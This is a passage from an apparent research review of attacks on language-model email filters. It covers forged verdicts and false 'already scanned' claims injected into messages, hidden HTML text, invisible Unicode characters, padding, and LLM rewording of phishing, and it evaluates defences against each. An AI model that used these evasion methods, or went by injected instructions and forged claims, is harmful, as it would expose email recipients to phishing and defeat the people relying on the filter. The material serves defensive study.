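Developers also train models to give some parts of a prompt priority over others. In this instruction hierarchy, the developer's system message outranks the user's message, which outranks the output of tools such as a web search. OpenAI's published specification gives tool output no authority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines injection as a failure of the hierarchy when it causes behaviour that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction.

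Training can improve a model's resistance. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a set of training tasks in which instructions conflict. A version of GPT-5 Mini trained on them resisted injections better than the original and reached the ceiling of an internal test, without any change to the system message. But the attacks in that test were fixed in advance and were designed to make an agent do harmful things, such as send malicious emails, rather than to change a label. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) proposes a remedy that requires no training, in which the same model separately checks whether it has followed the hierarchy.

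The ranking doesn't work for every task, so a filter can't rely on presenting each email as the output of a tool, which has the lowest rank. This layout usually didn't help in Gros and Gleave's tests, though they had expected it to. Attacks succeeded more often with tool output than without it in 29 of 60 comparisons, and less often in only one. With GPT-5.4 and a warning, moving the answer being judged into tool output raised the attack success rate from 2% to 63%. An earlier test of the same idea, which they cite, found a success rate of just 1% on GPT-4o mini, but it used a simple command to ignore previous instructions and didn't involve judging.

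Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn to trust tools because search results and program output are usually correct in training. This would explain why many of the successful attacks included a claim that a system had already verified the answer. It also suggests that the hierarchy is a limited defence for filters, because a false report of a clean scan doesn't contradict the instruction to classify the email. A model could rank every instruction correctly and still accept the false report.

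More reasoning before the verdict may help. When Gros and Gleave replayed the attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning set to medium, those with answers in tool output succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 97% at the default setting. They didn't search for new attacks against the reasoning version, and such attacks might succeed more often.

### Separate fields for the question and the content

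Some services accept the question and the content in separate fields. One is Jev, made by TypeSafe AI and included in Abnormal's post on classifying email. The developer defines the questions in advance, and Jev returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. This separation protects the verdict only if an attacker can't change the verdict without editing the question.

Li and colleagues tested whether forging parts of Jev's structured input could get messages past it. When Jev screened for harmful requests, none of eight forgeries got a blocked request through. When it screened for phishing, it caught 62 of 100 phishing emails before any attack. A forged moderation verdict got 19% of those 62 past it, and a forged verdict from an earlier moderation service got 24% past. The two together got 29% past, which would have left Jev catching about 44. With so few emails,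 the 95% confidence interval around the 29% runs from roughly 19% to 41%, and the differences between the forgeries could be due to chance.

Whether an email attacker could carry out these forgeries depends on the filter's code. At least some of the forgeries reached Jev as extra fields in a structured record. An attacker can't add a field if the code puts the whole message into one field and creates the others itself. But senders can write their own headers, so if the filter copies every header into the record, an attacker could add one that looks like another scanner's verdict. The receiving server already has to delete forged Authentication-Results headers for the same reason. If the attacker can write only in the body, the forged verdict becomes ordinary false context, and these results don't show how well it would work in that form.

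Even the order of the fields can matter. In *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, Liu (2026) had Jev grade 200 answers that each mentioned the right number but ended with an explicit wrong one. Jev should have rejected them all. When the fields were sorted alphabetically, adding a single colon to the answers raised the number it accepted from 2 to 52. It accepted none when the fields were in their original order, with or without the colon. Jev passed the basic accuracy checks in both orders, so a test on ordinary inputs would not have revealed the problem. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors in the responses that Liu received. The experiment concerned arithmetic rather than email, but it is a reason for designers to run attack tests on the exact request format that their filter uses. *FlipJev* (2026) looks for text endings that mislead such models on many different inputs.

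### Injection detectors

A detector checks the message for injected text before the filter runs or alongside it. This works only if injections look different from ordinary content, which is hard to assume in email because ordinary messages are full of instructions to reply, sign or pay. *AlignSentinel* (2026) addresses this problem by separating instructions that conflict with the user's task from harmless instructions and from text with no instructions. For a filter, it matters whom the instruction is meant for. A request to confirm a password is meant for the recipient, and the filter should treat it as evidence about the message, while a request to return the label "safe" makes sense only if a model is the reader.

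Some detectors look for text to which a language model assigns low probability, since automatically optimised attacks often look like gibberish. Others give the model a small test task along with the suspect text and check whether it still completes the task. In their survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) report that these two methods missed at least 70% of the injections produced by JudgeDeceiver, an optimisation method from 2024. The everyday strings that Li, Wu and Liu found are also hard for the first method to detect, because a language model assigns them fairly high probability.

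Deleting suspicious text before judging also has mixed results. Li, Wu and Liu removed all attack strings that contained special symbols, role markers or words for a verdict. The remaining strings got 1.4% of wrong answers past Omni-Judge, a specialised judge, down from 30.4%. They still got 94.5% past Qwen3-30B, down from 98.3%, because plain text also worked. In these tests, too, the string replaced the whole answer.

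A model built specifically for screening isn't necessarily safer. When Li and colleagues added a bare statement that the text was a training example, Llama Guard 3, Meta's general safety classifier, missed 62% of the phishing it had previously flagged. The same statement made Prompt Guard 2, Meta's injection detector, flag more injections. Defenders would want that response, but it doesn't show that Prompt Guard 2 would recognise false context written as normal business text, such as a footer claiming that an antivirus program has scanned the email. Many legitimate emails end with such a footer, so a detector that flagged every one would be unusable.

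### Why removing the model's tools does not protect the label

No current method reliably stops injection, so security engineers often try to limit the damage. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* describes injection as a risk to manage and recommends restricting what a model can access and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. This works well against some attackers' goals. For example, a filter that can't send email can't forward a stolen document, even if an injection misleads it.

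Let $q$ be the developer's question and $m$ the message, so that the label is some function $f(q, m)$. A designer can make sure that $m$ never triggers a tool, but can't remove $m$ from this function, because the filter would then give every message the same label. The attacker writes $m$ and so always has some influence on the label. The designer wants the model to use the message as evidence of what the sender is trying to do, without accepting the sender's own claims about it. No access rule can enforce that distinction, since the evidence and the claims are in the same text.

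Injected text can disrupt a model even when the model's only task is to give a label. Jev has no tools and can't write a sentence, yet forged verdicts changed its phishing labels. *Clouding the Mirror* provides evidence that doesn't depend on forged fields. The researchers asked models a yes-or-no question, whether a web page asks for login details, and added faint text to screenshots of 40 pages. The attack succeeded on 8 pages with GPT-5 and 10 with Llama 4 Maverick, counting malformed answers as successes.

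The argument doesn't establish how often an attack on the label will succeed. GPT-5 with InjectDefuser failed on only 5 of 2,000 controlled pages, and Jev resisted every forged record when it screened harmful requests. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between Jev's two results to the task, because a harmful request matches a clear rule, whereas phishing calls for an overall judgement. If they are right, a designer might do better to have the model answer several factual questions instead of the single question of whether an email is phishing. The login-page test is a reason not to rely on this, since it used a factual question of that kind.

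### Signals that the injected text cannot change

Even if an attacker can influence the label, a designer can limit what a false label achieves. The age of a domain, the destination of a link and the history between two organisations don't change when the attacker adds a paragraph to the message. Microsoft's filter blocked a phishing campaign in which attackers apparently used AI to disguise malicious code. The filter analysed infrastructure, behaviour and message context, which the use of AI left largely unaffected (Microsoft, 2025). In the fake-browser case, Sublime flagged the email partly because of a redirect to a malicious domain and a sender domain that had never contacted the company before.

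Suppose an injection gets 29% of phishing past the model, and a separate check on links and senders misses 20% of it. If the system flags a message whenever either one flags it, and their failures are independent, only 5.8% of phishing gets past both. However, two checks that each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate mail would together flag almost 2%. The failures also stop being independent if the attacker sends the injection from a compromised account that the recipient already knows.

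The system should combine these signals outside the language model. If the operator instead puts the link check's result in the prompt, the attacker can write a competing result into the email. Cloudflare's separate risk score avoids this weakness because the language model's answer doesn't directly decide what happens to a message.

Using several language models gives less independence, since they all process the same injected text. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which attacks transferred between open models 50% to 63% of the time. Committees of seven different models still reduced the attack success rate to between 10% and 19%, while attackers evaded individual defences 32% to 67% of the time. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Running seven models on each message also costs more than running one.

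An overt injection can also help the defender. Ordinary correspondents have little reason to tell a filter what label to return, so text that does this is evidence of malice. Sublime's filter counted the fake browser data as a reason to flag the message, and Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have caught more of Hasan and colleagues' reworded phishing once it contained an injected line. An attacker's command therefore has to be explicit enough to affect the model but not so explicit that it exposes the message. False context avoids this problem if it resembles what legitimate businesses write.

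A filter that blocked every message containing an injection would also block some innocent mail, such as a sample that a security team forwards to a colleague or a newsletter that quotes one. An outsider could exploit the rule by typing an injection into a company's support form. The company's automatic reply would quote the injection, and the customer's filter would block the reply. A safer filter would treat an injection as strong evidence that a message is malicious, but send the message to review if it has no other warning sign.

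## Text the filter reads and the recipient does not see

A filter that judges messages by their text depends on processing the same text the recipient sees, but with HTML email it often doesn't. The sender supplies source code, which the recipient's mail program turns into a page, while the filter works on the source itself or on text that its own code has extracted. An attacker can therefore write text that reaches the model but never appears on the page. The attacker only needs to be able to write the message, so this falls within text-only delivery.

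### How text disappears from view

Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes how attackers hid text in malicious emails that the company's researchers saw between March 2024 and July 2025. The attackers shrank text to size zero, gave it the background colour, made it transparent, or put it in a box with no width that cut off the contents. They also used HTML comments, which are notes in the source code that mail programs don't display.

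Other methods of hiding text need no styling. Attackers can insert Unicode characters that have no visible shape, such as the zero-width space. They can also leave a long blank space below the lure and put more text beneath it, as in the email with fake browser data that Sublime Security analysed. Recipients would see that text if they scrolled down, but few have a reason to. *Clouding the Mirror* demonstrates that the same idea works on web pages, where a run of blank characters in a page's title can push the rest of the title out of the browser tab.

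Several of these methods are common. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the source and the displayed version of 386 phishing emails that people reported to a French service in 2024. One email could use several methods.

| Technique | Emails | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main message inside an image | 181 | 47.0% |
| Plain-text part that differs from the HTML part | 81 | 21.0% |
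| Invisible meaningful text | 59 | 15.3% |
| Long invisible random strings | 58 | 15.1% |
| Words split by HTML tags | 16 | 4.2% |
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | 1 | 0.3% |

Putting the message in an image creates the opposite mismatch, because the recipient sees words that a text extractor misses.

Attackers hide text to give the model instructions, to dilute a malicious message with harmless text, or to split words that a filter might look for. A defence against one of these uses may do nothing against another.

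### Hidden instructions

The most detailed measurements of hidden instructions come from phishing websites. *Clouding the Mirror* tested 25 injected messages, placing each one in eight locations on fake login pages for ten brands. Some locations, such as comments and page metadata, existed only in the source code. Others held tiny or faint text on the page itself. The models received the source, a screenshot and the page's address.

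Injected text that existed only in the source generally worked better than injected text in the rendered page. With a minimal prompt, injections placed only in the address succeeded in 20.0% of cases against GPT-5 and 33.5% against Grok 4 Fast, but never against Gemma 3. InjectDefuser reduced these rates to zero for GPT-5 and 8.0% for Grok 4 Fast.

InjectDefuser leaves hidden text in place and relies largely on the model to follow its warnings, which would explain why it protected GPT-5 so much better than Llama 4 Maverick. On GPT-5, the defence took about 3 of the 15 seconds needed to analyse each site.

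HTML emails have the same basic weakness, since they can also contain comments, undisplayed elements and faint text. The success rates don't carry over directly, because a filter that extracts only visible text never gives the model the comments and metadata where the attack worked best. Mail programs also generally don't run scripts, which removes some hiding places, but an email's plain-text part adds one that websites lack. InjectDefuser's list of real domains is less useful for email. A website's address shows which domain served the page, but the From line of an email can be forged, so the filter needs sender verification before it can make the same comparison.

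Researchers who searched real phishing sites for injections aimed at language-model detectors found no clear examples. Hidden instructions have a longer record in email, but some of them don't target the filter. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign in which the hidden text addressed the recipient's AI assistant and could make its summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. If a filter removes the hidden text only from its own copy and delivers the original, that assistant is still exposed.

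Attackers can also encode instructions entirely in invisible Unicode characters, but a model has to decode these before it can follow them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) hid wrong answers this way in trivia questions and tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. Without tools or a hint about the encoding, no model gave the hidden answer more than 1.1% of the time. With tools but no hint, the rate was at most 11%. Some models almost always gave the hidden answer when they could run code and the prompt explained the encoding.

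An email attacker can't normally edit the filter's prompt to explain how to decode hidden instructions. For a filter that only returns a label, encoded instructions therefore seem much less dangerous than ordinary sentences in invisible type, which need no decoding. However, Graves tested whether models obeyed instructions about trivia, not whether they changed a phishing label, and an attacker could try putting the explanation in the email itself.

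### Padding with harmless text

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott described a fake cloud-storage renewal notice that hid text from a real Adidas newsletter at font size zero. The attacker apparently copied the text from a public archive of marketing emails, where it is easy to find wording that filters have already accepted. A second email, about health insurance, contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's system flagged both emails, the first based on signals such as brand impersonation, suspicious links and a first-time sender.

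Padding was originally a way to defeat filters that score words. Suppose a filter gives each word a weight $w_i$, positive for suspicious words and negative for harmless ones, and blocks a message when

$$S = \sum_i w_i > 0$$

If a filter adds up fixed word weights and the words of a lure total 12, then 300 hidden words with an average weight of −0.05 bring the total down to −3, and the message passes. A language model doesn't add up fixed word weights, so hidden words may affect it much less, or differently.

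There is little direct evidence on language models. Cisco Talos showed that a small piece of hidden text in one phishing email could make GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, describe the email's purpose as scheduling a meeting rather than requesting action. This is a single example, and the model was describing the email rather than deciding whether it was phishing.

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measured the effect of padding on many more texts, though none were phishing emails. They used a small model called Laya, which chooses among listed options and writes no text. When they added 100 words of neutral boilerplate after the text, a version of Laya they had trained further got wrong 17% of the answers it had previously gotten right. With 300 words, it got 16% of them wrong. The amount of padding therefore made little difference, contrary to what the word-score formula would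 predict.

Attackers evidently think padding is worth the effort. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), from the security vendor Barracuda, reports more than a million phishing emails since April with hidden stories and notes. All were part of one campaign that promised gift cards or expiring reward points. Barracuda says that such text can mislead language models but gives no test results or success rate. Dalmiere and colleagues found no significant link between invisible text and the scores from SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter.

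Hidden text can also interfere with steps that run before the filter judges a message. Cisco Talos found an English phishing email containing hidden French words that had confused Microsoft's language detection. If a filter chooses its prompt or model by detected language, an attacker can influence that choice without including any instructions to the model.

### Invisible characters inside words

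A Microsoft study published on 3 September 2026 described a phishing campaign that split words with Unicode tag characters, which are invisible copies of the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation. They were created to label the language of a text, a use that is now largely obsolete. Security researchers had made them well known as a way to hide instructions for AI systems, and Microsoft had written a rule to detect such instructions in email.

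The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The researchers looked at a sample and found no instructions. The attacker had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" in offers of business loans. The recipient saw the normal word, but the message no longer contained it as an unbroken string.

In its first phase, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages each weekday and almost none at weekends. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* notes that Microsoft gives two dates for the peak, 26 February in the text and 11 February in a chart caption. ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform, relayed most of the messages, which came from about 150 sender domains with names built from a small set of financial words. Heavy use of the characters ended after 15 May, though the wider campaign continued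 without them.

Microsoft's filter flagged more than 99% of the messages through layers that didn't depend on detecting the tag characters, such as sender reputation, link checks and text classification. TNW concludes that the evasion failed. That seems fair for this campaign, but the figure doesn't show whether the characters can mislead a filter that judges text alone, because reputation checks could have stopped most of the messages even if every text classifier had missed them. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the remaining messages reached an inbox. At the campaign's peak, 1% would have been nearly 24,000 messages a day.

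The invisible character matters to a language model because it changes how the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. A common word like "funding" may be a single token, which the model has learned from many examples to associate with loans and offers. With a tag character in the middle, the tokeniser may instead produce "fun", one or more tokens for the tag character, and "ding". A tag character takes up four bytes, so a tokeniser that handles unfamiliar characters byte by byte can turn it into as many as four tokens. The model then has to reconstruct the word from fragments that rarely occur together. It can often do this from the surrounding words, and one split word may have little effect.

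Heavy splitting can do much more damage, at least to a small model. When Khan and P inserted a zero-width space after every character, the further-trained Laya lost 72% of its right answers. Across 16 kinds of character edit, the loss closely followed the growth in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96. An edit that reversed the text direction but left most tokens unchanged reduced right answers by only 2.6%. The loan campaign used far fewer invisible characters than the most damaging of these edits, so its effect can't be estimated from the 72% figure.

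Senders can also split words with hidden ordinary characters. Park and colleagues show a button whose visible label offered a document from the US Social Security Administration, but whose source had hidden digits between the visible characters. A filter that only deletes unusual characters would keep those digits.

### Normalising characters

Normalisation removes invisible characters and converts variant forms to standard ones before anything else examines the text. The table compares it with two other ways of making the text the filter reads match what the recipient sees, and shows which tricks an attacker can still use in a message with no HTML.

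| Attacker's method | Does normalisation remove it? | Does deleting hidden HTML remove it? | Does reading a rendered image avoid it? | Possible in plain text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-zero or transparent text | No | If a rule covers the method | Yes | No |
| Text close to the background colour | No | If the code compares colours | Not reliably | No |
| HTML comments | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-rendering characters | If the list includes them | No | Yes | Yes |
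| Look-alike letters | If the code converts them | No | Usually | Yes |
| Text below a long blank space | No | No | Only if the image stops above it | Yes |

Khan and P tested two normalisers. The broader one removed all invisible formatting characters, converted look-alike letters and deleted suspicious sentences. It cut the share of right answers lost to Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on unaltered texts, but they had written it with the list of attacks in mind. They wrote the narrower one from only some of the attacks and froze it before testing it on the others, and it left the loss at 23.7%. Designers should therefore remove whole classes of invisible characters, not just those used in past attacks.

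Neither version reduced the success of padding. The broader one even raised the average success rate of the padding attacks from 21.6% to 26.6%.

Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character can break Indic scripts and combined emoji. Tag characters are used in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales, and the first version of Microsoft's rule kept matching emails that contained them. A filter can avoid most of the harm by normalising only its own copy and delivering the original, but it still needs testing on genuine mail in the languages its users write. For example, converting every Cyrillic look-alike would garble Russian messages, so the narrower normaliser converted them only inside words with Latin letters.

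### Removing hidden HTML or reading the rendered message

Normalisation does not affect the hidden newsletter, because it consists of ordinary letters. A filter can remove it by following the message's styling rules and deleting the text they hide, but it has to check for many ways of hiding text. Park and colleagues deleted only elements with a "hidden" attribute or a style that switched off their display, which would have left both the size-zero newsletter and the faint novel in place. Barracuda's campaign combined several methods, including cropping the text and moving it thousands of pixels off the screen, so that it would stay hidden if a scanner reversed one of them. *PhantomLint* (2025) argues that a detector should not depend on the hiding method at all, because there are too many, including covering text with an image.

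Rendering is meant to give the filter only the text the recipient sees. The filter displays the message as a mail program would, takes a picture, and extracts the words with optical character recognition (OCR). Microsoft's filter can do this. Rendering also recovers text inside images, which nearly half of Dalmiere and colleagues' emails used for their main message. It usually removes invisible characters too. In tests of *PiMRef* (2025), a phishing detector that works on rendered email, inserting invisible characters at random positions did not change the rendered text.

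Hossary and Tomasin (2025), in *VBSF*, compared classifiers on an email's source and on the text that OCR extracted from an image of the email. A support vector machine's accuracy rose from 80% on the source to 96% on the OCR text, while AdaBoost scored 96% on both. Their full system, which also classified the image itself, reached 98.3%. These results are weak evidence about hidden text, because most of the emails came from old public collections and the researchers had added spam tricks to only a few. The improvement may largely reflect how badly some classifiers handle raw HTML.

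Rendering messages before filtering them also has limits. Faint text may be legible to a model but not to a person, and *Clouding the Mirror* found that models with better vision were better at reading visually subtle injections. Legitimate emails often contain several layouts and display the one that suits the recipient's screen, so a filter that renders the desktop version may not read the same text that a phone user sees. OCR can misread poor images and is expensive to run on every message.

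Visible text far below the lure is harder to defend against because the filter and the recipient receive the same page. A full-length image of the message includes the text, so comparing the source with the image reveals nothing hidden. Cutting the image off after the first screen would exclude the padding but would let an attacker put the malicious request lower down. A filter could instead judge the first screen and the whole message separately and act on the more suspicious verdict. This should help against padding below a lure that looks malicious by itself, but judging each message twice requires more computation and gives the filter two chances to flag legitimate mail by mistake.

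### Hidden text as a warning sign

A filter can also count concealed text as evidence against a message. How well this works depends on how often legitimate senders also conceal text. Tag characters are a strong signal because they are rare in normal mail. After Microsoft excluded the three flags, the remaining matches from before the campaign came mostly from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it also treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious.

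Hidden HTML is a weaker signal. Cisco Talos found it much more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but legitimate senders hide the preview line that appears beside the subject in an inbox, alternative layouts for small screens, and tracking images. Suppose 15.3% of phishing emails contain invisible meaningful text, as in Dalmiere and colleagues' sample, and that 1 in 1,000 legitimate emails does too. If 1 message in 1,000 is phishing, the precision of a rule that flags all such text is

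$$\frac{0.153 \times 0.001}{0.153 \times 0.001 + 0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 13\%$$

The assumed rate of hidden text in legitimate email is probably too low, because hidden preview lines are common in marketing email. The rule would also miss the 85% of phishing messages that contain no hidden text.

The content of hidden text is more informative than its presence. A hidden preview line normally relates to the visible message, whereas a passage from a novel has no connection with a health insurance notice. Sublime's language-model analyst detected this mismatch and classified the irrelevant story as an evasion technique. But a model can compare the hidden and visible text only if both are in its prompt, and any instructions in the hidden text could then affect the verdict. It would be safer for ordinary code to measure how much text is hidden, identify the method used to hide it, and combine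 these results with the model's verdict on the visible text.

### When only plain text arrives

An organisation could remove HTML and deliver every message as plain text. Attackers could then no longer hide text using font sizes, colours, comments or undisplayed elements, but they could still use invisible characters, look-alike letters and long blank spaces.

Tests on text messages suggest that the character tricks survive delivery. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports sending ten messages per attack type from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both SMS and its newer replacement, RCS. The invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact and displayed identically on both phones. Email systems may process characters differently, but Microsoft's campaign shows that tag characters can reach a mail filter in large numbers.

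Using plain text removes the mismatch only if the recipient sees the plain text too. If the filter examines the plain-text part while the mail program displays the HTML, an attacker can write a harmless version for the filter and a malicious one for the recipient. About a fifth of Dalmiere and colleagues' emails had mismatched parts of this kind. A filter can avoid this problem by judging both parts, but it still has to clean the HTML.

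## Rewording a malicious message so that it reads as ordinary mail

In a rewording attack, the attacker changes the wording of a malicious message but keeps its request. *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a threat to block the recipient's mailbox within 24 hours, which is reworded as a polite notice that an upgrade is available, with the same link. Unlike a prompt injection, the reworded message contains no instructions to the filter and no hidden text, so defences that look for these have nothing to detect. The filter can read the same words as the recipient and still pass the message.

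The attack tests the assumption that malicious messages read differently from legitimate ones. Every filter that judges messages by their text alone depends on that assumption to some extent.

### Good words against statistical spam filters

Spammers first disguised their messages by adding words rather than rewriting them. They added "good words", which are common in legitimate mail, to get past the word-scoring filters of the early 2000s.

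In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu made 1,000 variants of one short spam message by adding 100 random words to each from a list of common English words. The filter SpamBayes labelled 943 legitimate and 57 unsure. When the words came from a full dictionary instead, it labelled none legitimate. A second filter, CRM114, caught every variant in both tests.

A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, chose words that were frequent in sources such as news articles but rare in spam. They estimated that an attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters by adding fewer than 150 words, but the best source of words depended on the filter. Words from news articles worked best against one filter, where 112 were enough, and worst against the other, where it took 735. Random dictionary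 words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Frequent retraining made the filters more resistant.

Filters that add up word weights still have this weakness. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a linear detector that random padding did not fool, but that missed more attacks when the padding consisted of words with strongly negative weights, such as "please" and "minutes". An attacker would have to know the weights to choose those words, and the detector detects prompt injections rather than phishing.

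One defence against spam padded with good words, meaning words common in legitimate mail, is to split each message into segments and judge them separately. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, review two studies in which such filters resisted good words better than ordinary filters did. The defence works because padding leaves the original spam intact in some segment, which rewording does not.

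### The SpamAssassin experiment

Language models made it cheap to rewrite a whole message. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo make old spam less aggressive and replace spam-like phrases while preserving all links, at a cost of about 0.17 cents per email. SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of the rewritten emails.

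Josten and Weis removed most of the headers from their test emails so that SpamAssassin's verdict would depend mainly on the text. Of 137 reworded spam emails, 101 (73.7%) then passed the filter. But without those headers, SpamAssassin had already missed 91% of the unaltered spam, and the rewording test used only messages that it still caught. With the original headers, 107 of 1,135 reworded emails (9.4%) passed. This second test is closer to how people use SpamAssassin, although the emails were almost 20 years old.

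The experiment is stronger evidence that rewriting sentences works better than swapping words. When Josten and Weis only replaced spam-like words with milder ones, at most 0.4% of the emails got through.

GPT-3.5 refused roughly 20–25% of the requests, and GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. A designer still can't rely on refusals to stop attackers, because GPT-4o polished nearly all the phishing emails that Hasan and colleagues gave it.

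### Two types of filter on the same emails

Afane and colleagues compared trained classifiers, which learn the task from labelled emails, with general language models that receive a prompt. One of their test sets had 400 legitimate emails and 400 phishing emails, mostly financial scams. They had GPT-4o reword the phishing emails twice, once from instructions alone and once with three worked examples. The instructions were to remove urgency, deadlines and sums of money, greet the recipient properly, and still ask for the same information.

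| Filter | Type | Missed, original | Missed, reworded from instructions | Missed, reworded with examples | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Trained classifier | 12 | 51 | 64 | 25 |
| Support vector machine | Trained classifier | 10 | 57 | 82 | 21 |
| Logistic regression | Trained classifier | 7 | 65 | 73 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | Language model | 1 | 28 | 35 | 6 |
| Llama 3 | Language model | 4 | 19 | 33 | 8 |
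| Claude 3 Sonnet | Language model | 10 | 34 | 37 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 16 | 46 | 63 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Language model | 14 | 76 | 89 | 18 |

The table gives counts out of 400 because the recall figures in the paper mix the two classes of email. The rewording made every filter miss more phishing. The best language models missed about half as many reworded emails as the trained classifiers and raised fewer false alarms, but Gemini 1.5 did worse than any of the classifiers. Gmail's filter missed 4 emails before the rewording, and 49 and 51 after it.

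Some of the reworded emails may have been less dangerous to recipients. An advance-fee scam depends on the promise of a large sum, but GPT-4o had instructions to leave sums out. Afane and colleagues did not test whether people would still fall for the new versions.

### Later tests of trained classifiers

In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, Liu and Stirewalt tested DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify email. It caught 99.7% of unaltered phishing messages, 95.9% when harmless words were added at the start, 99.0% when they were added at the end, and 88.0% after another model rewrote the messages in a professional style. Their poster gives no false positive rate for DistilBERT.

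*CyberCane* (2026) found much less effect when only the author of the phishing changed. The test kept the same mix of legitimate mail and set each method's threshold for a false positive rate of about 1%. Three trained classifiers caught 92% to 93% of phishing written by language models, compared with 90% to 93% of unfamiliar phishing written by people. Only a method that compared words with those in known phishing did badly, catching 27.2% of the machine-written phishing and 44.0% of the human-written phishing. The test used different emails rather than the same ones before and after rewording, so its results don't contradict Liu and Stirewalt's. They suggest that fluent machine-written prose isn't enough to hide a phishing email.

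Using a language model to write mail may cause more trouble for legitimate senders than for phishers. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, trained classifiers on real mail and tested them on phishing and legitimate mail written by language models. Their main classifier's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 89.6%. Its recall rose slightly, from 97.2% to 98.3%, but its precision fell from 97.5% to 82.3%. These figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 2% to about 18%. An operator who saw only the drop in accuracy might conclude that the classifier was missing phishing and make it stricter, which would increase the false alarms.

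Retraining on reworded mail can recover some of the lost detection. In Afane and colleagues' tests, it raised the accuracy of the three trained classifiers by 10 to 13 percentage points. But the test set contained only reworded phishing, so the improvement could have come with more false alarms. Generated mail can't replace real mail in training. The simplest network that Eskandarian and colleagues trained on generated mail alone caught only 45% of real phishing.

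### Later tests of language-model filters

The LLM-PEA tests showed that rewording affects the accuracy of some newer language models much more than others. Toth and colleagues had a language model write six new versions of each of 3,300 emails, changing the length and the organisations but keeping the purpose. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, was less accurate on the new versions than on the originals, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was up to 2 percentage points more accurate.

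That result is encouraging for newer models but doesn't measure resistance to an attack. The new versions were meant to be varied rather than to evade a filter, and the accuracy figure also counts cases where a model confused spam and legitimate mail. For 43 phishing emails, Qwen labelled the original and all six new versions legitimate when it had only the subject and body.

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested how well language models with no special training for the task could detect fake news. They judged the original articles well, but the most damaging style rewrites pushed their accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The models were also confident in many of the wrong answers, so a filter that sends only low-confidence verdicts to review might miss such errors. The effect may not carry over to email, because those rewrites made the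 text more emotional, whereas phishing rewrites usually make it calmer.

### A limit on every text classifier

However good the model is, a filter that judges only text can't separate malicious from legitimate mail better than the texts themselves differ. Let $P$ be the distribution of malicious texts and $Q$ the distribution of legitimate ones. Any filter with two labels divides all possible texts into a set $A$ that it flags and the rest, which it passes. Its recall $r$ is $P(A)$, the share of malicious mail in the flagged set, and its false positive rate $f$ is $Q(A)$, the share of legitimate mail there. The total variation distance $d$ is the largest difference between these two shares that any division could produce:

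$$d = \max_A\,[P(A) - Q(A)], \qquad \text{so} \qquad r - f \le d$$

The distance is 0 if every text is equally common in malicious and legitimate mail, and 1 if no text ever occurs in both. Suppose it is 0.3 and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%. Then recall can't exceed 0.3 + 0.001, or 30.1%. If 1 message in 1,000 is malicious, precision can't exceed about 23%. A larger model or a better prompt won't raise either limit.

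The limit on how much malicious mail a filter can catch may be even lower than the distance between the distributions of malicious and legitimate text implies, because reaching that limit may require flagging far more legitimate mail than an operator would accept. For example, if no text is more than 100 times as common in malicious mail as in legitimate mail, a filter that flags 0.1% of legitimate mail can catch at most 10% of malicious mail.

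Rewording shrinks the distance between phishing and legitimate mail by replacing texts that are rare in legitimate mail with texts that are common there. Suppose 70% of phishing messages and 2% of legitimate ones threaten the reader with a deadline, and the two kinds of mail are otherwise indistinguishable. The distance is 0.68. If attackers reword their messages until only 20% of phishing contains such a threat, the distance falls to 0.18. A filter that flags these threats still flags 2% of legitimate mail, but it catches 20% of phishing instead of 70%.

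Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, scored emails and other messages for pairs of persuasion techniques, such as authority combined with scarcity. In text written by people, every pair they report scored higher in phishing than in legitimate messages. In text written by language models, only 2 of 21 pairs did. The models made phishing more persuasive, but for most pairs they raised the scores of legitimate messages even more. This suggests that legitimate senders who use language models can also narrow the gap between phishing and legitimate mail, even if attackers change nothing.

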